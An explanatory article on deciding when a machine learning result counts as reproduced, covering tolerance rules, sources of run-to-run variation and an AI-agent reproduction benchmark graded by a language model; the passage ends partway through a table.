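# Deciding when a machine learning result counts as successfully reproduced

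## What has to be settled before a result can be called reproduced?

Machine learning researchers train a program on data, measure how well it does a task, and publish the number. Reproduction means obtaining results consistent with those a paper reports, using either the original code or new code written from the paper's description. Researchers do it to check a claim before they build on it. More recently, benchmark builders have made it a test for AI agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. The new number rarely matches the published one exactly, so someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

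*SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way of adapting CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to new image classification tasks. It reports an accuracy (the share of images labelled correctly) of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs showing different kinds of land use. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) later included this number among the results that AI agents had to reproduce. If someone repeated the experiment and got 77.9% (an invented figure), whether the reproduction succeeded would depend on which result they set out to match, how they measured the difference between the results, how large a difference they allowed, and how large an experiment they ran.

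### The parts of the experiment

A training run is one complete execution of the learning procedure, from starting values to finished model. In SharpZO, a run adjusts 512 numbers that shape the text prompt given to CLIP and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. Much of the run is random. The program draws the starting values at random, then tries 40 random candidates at each step of the first stage. In the second stage, it changes the numbers slightly in random directions to find which way the error falls.

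A program takes its random choices from a generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. If nothing else changes, the same seed leads to the same choices and the same model, while a different seed leads to a slightly different model and usually a different accuracy. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, point out that fixing the seed makes runs agree without making the finding more robust, and they ask researchers to report the variation over several runs. The results table in the SharpZO paper gives 79.42% with no spread.

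Researchers measure a model's accuracy on the test set, the part of the data they keep out of training. This separation is easy to break. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways this happens, including having duplicates in both the training and test data and using test data to choose the model's inputs. A rerun with any of these flaws could match the original 79.42% exactly and still not show how accurate the model is on new data.

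A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat. On EuroSAT, CLIP with no adaptation scores 47.60%. BlackVIP and ZIP, two earlier methods that work under the same restrictions as SharpZO, score 73.10% and 74.19%. Baselines matter because most machine learning papers claim an improvement, which is a difference between two numbers, and either number may fail to reproduce.

A faithful run carries out the paper's experiment correctly, whatever number comes out. A false fail occurs when a rule rejects a faithful run, and a false pass occurs when it accepts a wrong or incomplete one. Every rule for judging reproductions trades one error against the other.

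### Four choices behind one verdict

The target is the specific result that a reproduction must match, together with its metric and experimental setup. A paper contains many possible targets. In the same table as the 79.42%, Yang and colleagues report 80.77% on EuroSAT with a different image encoder (the part of CLIP that reads the picture) and an average of 75.64% over eleven datasets. If the target is the average, a single rerun on EuroSAT cannot show whether it has been reproduced. If the target is the claim that SharpZO beats ZIP, a rerun that scores 77.9% succeeds, although its lead is 3.71 points rather than the original 5.23. Naming the method and the dataset may still not identify a single result. For a dataset of pet photographs, the paper reports 94.06% in its main table and 93.46% in a later comparison, although the figures for the other three datasets in that comparison match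 the main table exactly.

The paper also contains a real rerun, in which Yang and colleagues ran ZIP themselves and printed their results next to the ones its creators had published. The two averages over eleven datasets are 70.98% and 70.57%, which nearly anyone would call a match. On EuroSAT, however, the rerun is 9.59 points higher than the published figure, and on a dataset of flowers it is 19.30 points lower. Whether the rerun counts as a success or a serious failure therefore depends on whether the target is the average or the flowers result.

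The measure of difference also has to be settled. The gap between 79.42% and 77.9% is 1.52 percentage points, or 1.9% of the reported accuracy. The same gap raises the error rate from 20.58% to 22.1%, a relative increase of 7.4%. A rule that allows a 3% relative difference therefore accepts the rerun when applied to accuracy but rejects it when applied to the error rate.

| Rule | Accuracies it accepts | Verdict on 77.9% |
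|---|---|---|
| Within 1 percentage point of the reported accuracy | 78.42% to 80.42% | Rejected |
| Within 2 percentage points of the reported accuracy | 77.42% to 81.42% | Accepted |
| Accuracy within 3% of the reported accuracy | 77.04% to 81.80% | Accepted |
| Error rate within 3% of the reported error rate | 78.80% to 80.04% | Rejected |
| Better than ZIP | Above 74.19% | Accepted |

The tolerance band is the range around the reported value within which a new result counts as a match. In this case, the paper's own ablations (runs in which the researchers alter one component to see what it contributes) suggest that a band wide enough to cover the small gap of 1.52 points could also pass an implementation that gets one of SharpZO's two main ideas wrong. SharpZO uses a new rule for choosing which of the 512 numbers to leave out of each random nudge. When Yang and colleagues replaced it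 with an older rule, the best variant they tried scored 78.07%. Any band around 79.42% that includes 77.9% also includes that variant. A band of two points also includes the 77.74% they got after reducing the "sharpness" term, which gives the method its name, to a hundredth of its usual strength. Narrowing the band to one point excludes these variants, but it could also reject a faithful run that had an unlucky seed. How often that would happen depends on the run-to-run variation, which the ablation tables don't report either.

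The last choice is scale. A reduced-scale run uses a smaller model, less data, fewer training steps or fewer test items than the original, usually because the full experiment costs too much. The 77.9% would be a shortfall if it came from a full run, but if the run stopped halfway through training, it might be good evidence for the paper, since further training could well have made up the difference. Yang and colleagues reran ZIP because its creators had capped their experiment at 5,000 queries to the model, while the new comparison trained every method for 20,000 steps. The larger budget may well account for the gain of 9.59 points on EuroSAT, though it is harder to see how it would account for the drop on flowers. Someone who compared the two EuroSAT figures without knowing the budgets would conclude that ZIP had failed to reproduce, when the two teams had run different experiments.

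These choices affect each other. A band of two points covers only two images in a run on a hundred test images, but many more in a full run on the complete test set.

### Repeatability, reproducibility, replicability

Official definitions mostly cover who does the work and with what materials. They don't specify how closely the results must match. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society for computing, defines three terms. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result again with the same setup. Reproducibility means that a different team gets it using the original team's materials, such as its code. Replicability means that a different team gets it using materials it developed independently.

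*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*, a 2019 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, instead defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same scientific question, each of which has obtained its own data.

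The two schemes give similar answers for much of science, but they often differ on machine learning. Suppose that someone writes new code for SharpZO from the paper and runs it on the public EuroSAT images. Under the ACM's definitions this is a replication, because the code is new. Under the National Academies' definitions it is strictly neither a reproduction nor a replication, because the first requires the same code and the second requires new data. Rebuilding a method and testing it on a shared public dataset is one of the most common ways to check a machine learning paper.

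Fields have also used "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. The ACM swapped its definitions of the two in 2020 to match usage elsewhere. Semmelrock and colleagues note that the meaning of reproducibility varies between fields and even within one. The 2026 *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, invites work on reproducibility, replicability and generalizability without defining any of them.

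Reproduction here can use either the original code or new code, and the text specifies which when the difference matters, as it often does. Gundersen and colleagues sort reproductions by what the original researchers shared: the text alone, text and code, text and data, or all of these. Semmelrock and colleagues add that the two ends of this scale provide different evidence. Running the same code on the same data makes agreement likely but repeats any mistake in the code. Agreement between independently written programs is harder to get and supports a broader conclusion.

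### Same outputs, same analysis, same conclusion

Gundersen and colleagues define reproducibility as the ability of independent investigators to draw the same conclusions by following the original documentation. They distinguish three levels at which a new experiment can agree with an earlier one.

Outcome reproducibility requires the same raw outputs. For an image classifier, a strict match means giving every test image the same label the original model gave it, even where that label was wrong. Analysis reproducibility allows the outputs to differ, provided that the original analysis, applied to the new outputs, leads to the same conclusion. Interpretation reproducibility allows both the outputs and the analysis to differ, as long as the conclusion is the same.

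Their example is a 1998 experiment in which Yann LeCun and colleagues compared kinds of neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The published material included the text and the images but not the code. Someone who repeats the comparison today has to write both networks again and run them on a different computer, and the new networks will almost certainly label some digits differently. The attempt then fails at the level of outcome, although nobody can check this because the labels assigned by the original networks were never published. But if the convolutional network, a design suited to images, again makes significantly fewer errors than the plain one, the attempt succeeds at the level of analysis. If the investigators measure quality by F1 score instead of error rate and the convolutional network still performs better, they have reproduced the interpretation.

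The same distinction applies to the hypothetical rerun of SharpZO. Accuracies of 77.9% and 79.42% on the same test images must come from different predicted labels, so the outcome differs. The conclusion that SharpZO beats ZIP may still hold, but a proper check would also rerun ZIP and test whether SharpZO's remaining lead is larger than chance would produce.

Strict outcome reproducibility can rarely be tested, because few studies share their outputs (only 4% of AI studies did in an earlier survey cited by Gundersen and colleagues). Most people who compare accuracies are therefore using a standard that is stricter than matching conclusions but looser than matching outputs, since two models can have the same accuracy and misclassify different images. Semmelrock and colleagues relax the definition of outcome reproducibility to an outcome that is the same or "adequately similar". Their definition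 doesn't specify how similar is adequate, so a tolerance rule is needed to decide that.

### From verdicts to a score

NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* states that reproducibility "is not a binary outcome". The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which becomes an official NeurIPS track this year, welcomes partial replications and well-documented failures as results in their own right. For a human reader, such a report is surely better than a single verdict, because it can explain that the ranking held, the margin shrank and one dataset gave odd results.

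A benchmark for AI agents has to simplify more, because it must reduce many attempts to a figure that people can compare. Its builders choose a set of papers and decide what the agent must achieve on each. The agent then works on each paper within a limit on time or computing power, and a grader (a program, a person or another language model) judges the attempt. The replication score is the share of papers on which the agent succeeded or, where the grader gives partial credit, an average of the marks. The two main kinds of task are rerunning the authors' released code, as in CORE-Bench, and rebuilding the experiment from the paper without that code, as in PaperBench. Salunkhe and colleagues include both kinds. When success depends on matching a number, the four choices affect every verdict and therefore the score. If its runs often end up a point or two from the reported value, the same agent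 can score well under one rule and poorly under another.

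## How much does the same experiment vary when it is run again?

The invented rerun of SharpZO ended 1.52 points below the reported accuracy. How much two runs ordinarily differ depends on the experiment. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a large image classifier several times with the same seed, and its accuracy varied by 0.05 points. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the same thirty mathematics questions on different hardware set-ups, and its accuracy varied by 9.15 points.

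Both figures are standard deviations, which measure how far results typically lie from their average. If the results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

### What can differ between two runs

A neural network computes its answers using a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step, using a small batch of examples each time. The random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In many experiments it also fixes random changes to the examples, such as cropping or mirroring an image, and which parts of the network the program switches off at each step.

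Other differences come from decisions researchers make before the final run. They split the data into training and test sets, often at random. They also search for good hyperparameters, which are settings that training doesn't adjust, such as how far the weights move at each step. A search tries a limited number of combinations and keeps the best, so a second search will usually end on different settings. Copying the published split and settings avoids both kinds of variation, but many papers don't give enough detail to do this.

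The remaining variation comes from the software and hardware. Two people can run the same code with the same seed but use different versions of the software libraries, a different model of GPU (the processor that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning) or a different number of GPUs. Batch size is another source of this variation when a trained model is answering questions, because it then determines only how many questions the GPU handles at once. During training, batch size is a hyperparameter, and changing it makes a different experiment. If an AI agent writes its own code, two attempts by the same agent can also produce different programs.

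### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. Yuan and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, stored in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Just above 1, the numbers BF16 can represent are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart.

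- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1.0 again.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same answer for these numbers. But adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in FP32 still gives two slightly different totals, depending on the order.

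A GPU adds a long list of numbers by dividing it among many small processors and then combining their partial sums. If it combines them in whatever order they finish, the total can change from one run to the next on the same machine. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports a test in which a GPU summed 100 lists of a million numbers, repeating each sum 10,000 times. The totals varied even in a 64-bit format, and how much they varied depended on the type of GPU.

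Software can force a GPU to perform operations in the same order every time, but this doesn't make two different GPU models produce the same results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that GPU models have different memory and divide up large multiplications differently. Networks trained on different GPU models can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

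Even a rounding error in the last digit can affect the rest of training, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an experiment that slightly changed a single weight before training began. After a short training run, the changed network and an otherwise identical one disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions, and a change made earlier in training caused more disagreement than one made later. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) attributes this sensitivity to the instability of training as a whole. It also reports that every source of randomness had a similar effect on how much the finished models differed. If that is right, running an experiment on a different GPU can change the result about as much as using a different seed.

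### Measurements on networks that researchers train from scratch

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tested the random choices in an experiment one at a time. They used five tasks: classifying small photographs, marking which object each pixel belongs to, judging whether a film review is positive, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting how strongly a protein fragment binds to an immune system molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained the network 200 times, changing only that source's seed. To vary the data split, they drew new training and test sets from the pooled data. They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search.

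Bouthillier and colleagues found that changing the data split had the largest effect. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. Changing the data order had about the same effect as changing the initial weights, and so, on average, did repeating the hyperparameter search. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so half the variance is still 71% of the standard deviation, and the smaller sources are not negligible. The effects also overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. On the tasks where the researchers could compare the two, the total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one record-setting paper to the next.

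A simple formula predicts most of the variation from the data split. If a model has accuracy p and the test set has n independent items, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 90%, this gives 0.3 points with 10,000 test items and 3 points with 100. The formula describes the variation due to which items end up in the test set. Using the original test set avoids this variation, so a one-point gap is stronger evidence of a problem in a reproduction that does so than in one that has to make its own split.

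Averaging over seeds removes less variation than researchers might expect. Runs that share a data split and hyperparameters tend to be high or low together. If each of k runs has variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ².

More runs shrink the first term, but the second approaches ρσ². In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was at best about as reliable as averaging two runs that repeated everything, including the hyperparameter search. Two teams can therefore each average over many seeds, report small error bars and still disagree if each made its own data split or ran its own hyperparameter search.

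One of the five tasks, pixel labelling, gave different results even when every seed was fixed. Bouthillier and colleagues couldn't make it repeat exactly, so they trained it 200 times with fixed seeds and treated the remaining spread as numerical noise. Other image networks repeated only after they switched on a deterministic mode. They also noticed that results changed with the GPU model and with the version of PyTorch, the library they used for training. Results on the protein task also changed with the model of the computer's main processor. They kept all of these constant and didn't measure how much each one mattered.

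Zhuang and colleagues measured this part, which they call noise from tooling. They trained the same networks in three ways: with everything free to vary, with different seeds but deterministic software and hardware settings, and with a fixed seed but ordinary settings. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, on one GPU model.

| Network and dataset | Average accuracy | Everything varies | Only the seed varies | Only the tooling varies |
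|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 62% | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

All three datasets consist of labelled photographs. Each figure comes from only ten trained networks, or five for ImageNet, so the small differences in the table don't mean much. For example, tooling alone appears to cause more variation on CIFAR-100 than tooling and seeds together, which is probably due to chance. The large differences are informative. A gap of 1.52 points is 15 standard deviations for ResNet-50 but fewer than two for the small network, although both are ordinary image classifiers. Much of the small network's variation came from its design. When Zhuang and colleagues added batch normalization, a common way to make training more stable, its standard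 deviation fell from 0.86 to 0.30 points.

The predictions varied far more than the accuracies. Two ResNet-50 networks trained with the same seed disagreed on 14.68% of the test images, almost as many as networks trained with different seeds (14.89%). Accuracy on a single class was also much less stable than overall accuracy, with a standard deviation up to 23 times as large on CIFAR-100. A tolerance suited to overall accuracy will therefore wrongly reject many faithful runs when the target is a result for one class or subgroup.

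Zhuang and colleagues also isolated the effect of the order in which numbers are added. They put all 50,000 training images into a single batch and changed only the order of the images. Mathematically, this should make no difference, because the program adds up the contributions of every image before it changes any weights. The finished networks still made different predictions. The researchers used a TPU, a Google processor designed to repeat its calculations exactly, so the differences came from the order of the data and not from random variation in the hardware.

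The deterministic settings that force exact repetition slow training, which is probably why many researchers leave them off. On the same GPU model as in the table, they increased GPU time by 1% to 85% for well-known networks. In the worst case, a test network with large filters on an older GPU, training took about 7.5 times as long.

Both of these 2021 studies used networks that are small by current standards, and Zhuang and colleagues trained on one device at a time, so their results don't cover training spread over several GPUs. A later paper, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, plots results from 4,000 runs per condition. After full training, changing any one of three sources (initial weights, data order or random changes to the images) gave as much variation as changing all three. After a single pass through the data, changing all three gave a standard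 deviation of 1.33 points, and changing only one gave 25% to 40% less variance. Fixing one seed while leaving the others free therefore does almost nothing to reduce variation by the end of a normal training run.

Few people can afford to train a language model repeatedly, so there is much less evidence about how much their results vary. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained seven extra copies of a small one to find out whether his improvements were larger than chance variation. The results depended quite a lot on the initial weights and only a little on randomness during training. This conflicts with the finding for image networks that all sources of randomness matter about equally, but seven runs by one person aren't enough to settle the question.

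A standard deviation can also be the wrong way to describe how results vary between runs. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) lists the result for each seed. Neural cellular automata are grids of cells that follow a shared, learned rule to form a picture. When all the cells updated together, one of five seeds produced an acceptable flower and the patterns from the other four died out. When the cells updated at different times, all five seeds worked. Someone who correctly repeated the first experiment with a new seed would most likely get no flower.

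### Language models without any retraining

Many reproductions in language model research involve no training. The researcher downloads a trained model, gives it the test questions and counts the correct answers. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. With greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token. This choice involves no randomness, so the same model should give the same answer each time.

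Yuan and colleagues tested four models on five sets of mathematics and programming questions. They ran each model in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. They did this in three number formats, including BF16 and FP16. These two use the same number of bits, but FP16 has finer steps between values. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, over the twelve set-ups for two of the models. AIME'24 has 30 competition questions and MATH500 has 500.

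| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. In one of its answers, the probabilities for the next word were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In another set-up, they were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead. Near ties like this are common in reasoning models, and rounding errors can change the chosen word at many points in an answer of many thousands of tokens. The DeepSeek model's answers on AIME'24 also varied in length, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

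Later papers, including *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), cite this result as a difference of up to nine points. This understates the difference, because the nine points are a standard deviation. Twelve results with a standard deviation of 9.15 must span at least 17.5 points, so the best and worst set-ups must have differed by at least six correct answers on the 30-question test.

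Calculating in FP32 removes nearly all of this variation, though it takes more memory and time. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and does the arithmetic in 32. Another approach is to make the software batch invariant, so that the answer to one question doesn't depend on which others share its batch. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, the batch-invariant programs from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, slow down the main multiplications by about 20% and still give different results on different GPU designs. The paper presents a method that also makes the results identical across designs. These methods don't help someone reproduce an older result from a set-up that lacked them. A repeatable answer is also only one of those the model could have given, and it may be unusually good or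 bad.

The inference backend, the program that runs the finished model, can affect results even more than the hardware. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular backends with a reference program. They used the same GPU, number format, prompts and greedy decoding, and processed one question at a time. Across 20 combinations of model and test, the median gap between the highest and lowest scores was 3.3 points, and 17 of the gaps were below 6. The largest was 16.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, where the DeepSeek model scored 78.47% with the reference program and 61.87% with the Ollama backend. Without Ollama, that gap would have been 4.9 points.

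Pape and colleagues repeated each measurement with twelve seeds, and both the 78.47% and the 61.87% had a standard deviation of zero. Someone who judged the variation from seeds alone would expect no difference between runs and would call any other score a failure. A prediction interval, the range that should contain one further run with a stated probability, would also understate the variation if the earlier runs all used one backend.

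Some of these differences probably shouldn't count as run-to-run variation. Pape and colleagues trace them partly to rounding and partly to default settings that change how a backend picks the next token. A careful person can find and correct a wrong default, so a shortfall caused by one is closer to a mistake in the reproduction. But the original paper often omits the information needed to check. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in use and found that the 35,000 machine learning papers they searched rarely named the one used.

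### Short tests

On a test of 30 questions, each question is worth about 3.3 percentage points. A model that answers 10 questions correctly instead of 9 scores 33.3% instead of 30.0%, and no score in between is possible on a single run. A rule that allows a difference of two percentage points therefore accepts only an identical score. On a test of 500 questions, the same rule allows a difference of ten correct answers.

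In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities, as is usual for such models. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the largest on AIME'24 and the 40-question AMC'23. In a later experiment with ten seeds and settings tuned for each model, most of the standard deviations on AIME'24 were between 3 and 8 points. The lower range is probably the better guide to a careful rerun, where scores would still vary by one or two questions in either direction.

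The variation depends on the model as well as the number of questions. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 30 questions, its score will have a standard deviation of 8.4 points. A model that always solves the same nine questions and never the others will also average 30%, but its score will not vary. Real models fall in between. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, for instance, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

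Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24. Some of that is probably luck, even though they averaged over several seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points and each cluster's score is an average of ten runs, the best and worst of five identical clusters will typically differ by about 4.4 points. They also compared two evaluation programs, averaging over only three seeds. One model scored 26.6% with both programs, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other.

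Variation this large can make a method appear to work when it has no effect. The OpenRS team reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests for models it made by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one of these models ten times on AIME'24, it averaged 28.9%, against 28.7% for the original model. They recommend using at least ten seeds for tests as small as AIME'24.

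### When the reported value is the best of several runs

So far, we have assumed that the reported value is as likely to lie above the mean as below it. That changes if researchers run an experiment several times and report only the best result. For five runs from a normal distribution, the highest result is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A faithful rerun is not selected this way, so its expected value is the mean, which is 1.16 standard deviations below the expected reported result. This expected shortfall is 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two runs, 1.54 for the best of ten and 1.87 for the best of twenty.

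If a paper reports the best of five runs, a faithful rerun has a one in six chance of beating that value, ignoring ties. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, because all six are runs of the same experiment and each is equally likely to be the highest.

If a paper reports the best of five runs, how far a single rerun is expected to fall short depends on how much results vary between runs. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the expected shortfall is 0.29 points, which would still count as a successful reproduction under most rules. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, it is 5.6 points.

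A rerun that scores lower may still have produced an equally good model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that, for standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, runs whose accuracy differs on the test set would differ very little on the wider population of images from which the test set was drawn. The highest-scoring network's lead is mostly due to chance in which images the test set contains.

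Researchers can select a lucky result without meaning to, for example by trying many hyperparameters and keeping the setting with the best test score, or by saving the network at several points in training and reporting the version that scores highest. Selection can also make a new method look better than an equally good baseline. If researchers report the best of five runs for the new method and a single run for the baseline, the new method will appear to lead by 1.16 standard deviations on average.

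## What happens when the rule is a fixed percentage?

The simplest tolerance rule is to choose a percentage in advance and accept any result within that percentage of the reported value. RECLAIM, the benchmark that uses SharpZO's EuroSAT accuracy as a target, allows 5%. For a reported value of 79.42%, any result from 75.45% to 83.39% passes, including the invented rerun at 77.9%.

### How RECLAIM grades a run

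In RECLAIM, published in September 2026, Salunkhe and colleagues selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Before any agent started, they fixed one target for each paper, choosing the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim. Four AI agents then attempted each paper once, giving 400 agent-paper pairs. Each agent received the paper, anything its authors had released, an allowance of GPU time and the reported value it had to match, but had to work out the experimental settings itself.

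For 62 of the papers, the target is a single number. A new result matches if it falls within the paper's stated tolerance or, if there is none, within 5% of the reported value in either direction. For another 21 papers, the result has to beat a baseline, and for 14 it has to clear a threshold. One paper's target is the size of an improvement, another's is a range, and the dataset lists no target type for a third.

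At least four of the 62 single-number targets include a plus-or-minus figure, and all four figures are smaller than 5%. One is an accuracy of 94.57 ± 0.33%. If the grader treats 0.33 as the paper's stated tolerance, a rerun must come within 0.33 points of 94.57 to pass. If the paper had left out the 0.33, a rerun could differ by 4.7 points and still pass. The rule would then be stricter for papers that reported their variation.

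The grader, a language model called Claude Sonnet 5, reads the logs and output files, traces each number to the command that produced it, and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as reproduced. Three people graded the same runs without seeing its scores, and its "reproduced" verdicts matched theirs fairly well (F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Score | What the run achieved | Verdict |
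|---|---|---|
| 10 | The right experiment, a result that meets the target, and no problems. If the result depends on chance, the agent fixed the seed or averaged several runs | Reproduced |
| 9 | The same, but with a single run and no fixed seed | Reproduced |
| 8 | A result that meets the target, with minor problems that don't change what the agent measured | Reproduced |
| 7 | The authors' own code and an honest report, but a result just outside the band. Also a result inside it with an unresolved departure from the paper's method, or a claim with all parts but one confirmed | Partial |

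A single unseeded run therefore loses one point if its result falls inside the band. If the result falls just outside, the run scores 7 at best and doesn't count toward the reproduction rate. The grader can recalculate a metric from saved outputs, but it doesn't repeat the experiment or widen the band, so it can't correct for an unlucky run. A fixed seed earns a 10, which is odd because a run with a fixed seed is still a single draw.

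Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers into three tiers. Papers in the Run tier came with code, data and trained weights. In the Retrain tier the weights were missing, so the agent had to train the model. In the Reimplement tier there was no code, so the agent had to write it from the paper.

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% | 27% |
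| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | 18% |

Of the 400 pairs, 73 ended in a reproduction. Of those, 52 scored 8 and only 21 scored 9 or 10. Each agent's rate in a tier comes from 33 or 34 single attempts, so small differences in the table mean little. Even for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate in the Run tier differed significantly from the rate in Reimplement but not from the rate in Retrain. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models as agents because of the cost. The rates describe four agents and shouldn't be read as the limit of what AI agents could do in 2026.

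### Where a 5% rule came from

An earlier study, Petrov and Macdonald's *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022), used the same percentage and explained why. The two researchers tried to reproduce the results of BERT4Rec, a neural network that predicts the next film, game or product a person will choose. Its creators had reported that it beat an earlier network, SASRec, on all four datasets they used. Later papers often disagreed, and BERT4Rec won only 86 of the 134 published comparisons that Petrov and Macdonald found.

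Researchers ran several versions of the BERT4Rec code and needed a rule for deciding which ones matched the original numbers. They expected some variation from the initial weights, the order of the data and the items randomly hidden during training. The test also added randomness by ranking each correct item against 100 randomly chosen wrong ones. The original paper gave only one measurement per dataset, so the researchers couldn't run a statistical test and looked for a rule of thumb instead.

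To choose a percentage, Petrov and Macdonald looked at a study of text classifiers. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained two kinds of network on six datasets, using ten seeds for each combination. The largest of the twelve standard deviations was 2.65 percentage points. Petrov and Macdonald cited this as evidence that the standard deviation "can reach 2.65%", assumed that ranking scores vary about as much as classification scores, and set a tolerance of 5% of the reported value in either direction.

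This is a weak basis for a general rule. The twelve standard deviations average 1.2 points, and the smallest is 0.23. The 2.65 comes from a collection of tweets about drug side effects, where giving every tweet the more common label would score 88.2%, better than the network's average of 84.6%. Madhyastha and Jain also kept the version of each network that did best on a measure other than accuracy, which may partly explain why accuracy varied so much. A spread of 2.65 points on an average of 84.6% is 3.1% in relative terms, so the figure became larger when it was used in a relative rule.

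None of this makes 5% a bad choice for BERT4Rec. Petrov and Macdonald openly described it as a heuristic, and they had no better basis for choosing a threshold. But their choice is not a reason to use 5% for image classifiers or language models.

### How often a faithful run fails

Suppose that the original result and the rerun are both ordinary runs of the same experiment. Each is a draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ. The difference between them has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2σ, because the variances of independent draws add. If the band extends a distance b on either side of the reported value, then

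pass probability = 2Φ(b/(√2σ)) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean.

With b = 5% and σ = 2.65%, b/(√2σ) is 1.33 and the pass probability is about 82%, so a faithful run fails about 18% of the time, even on the assumption behind the rule. The reported value is usually a single run too, so its random variation adds to the difference. If the reported value were the true mean, only about 6% of runs would fail, because 5% is nearly two standard deviations.

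The false-fail rate depends heavily on σ. It drops to about 2% if σ is 1.5% of the reported value, and it stays below 5% only if σ is less than about 1.8%. The table applies a 5% band to experiments with measured variation. The standard deviations in the first two rows come from Zhuang and colleagues, and the one in the last row comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Experiment | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | 5% band (points either side) | Faithful runs rejected |
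|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 77% | 0.10 | 3.9 | Almost none |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 62% | 0.91 | 3.1 | 2% |
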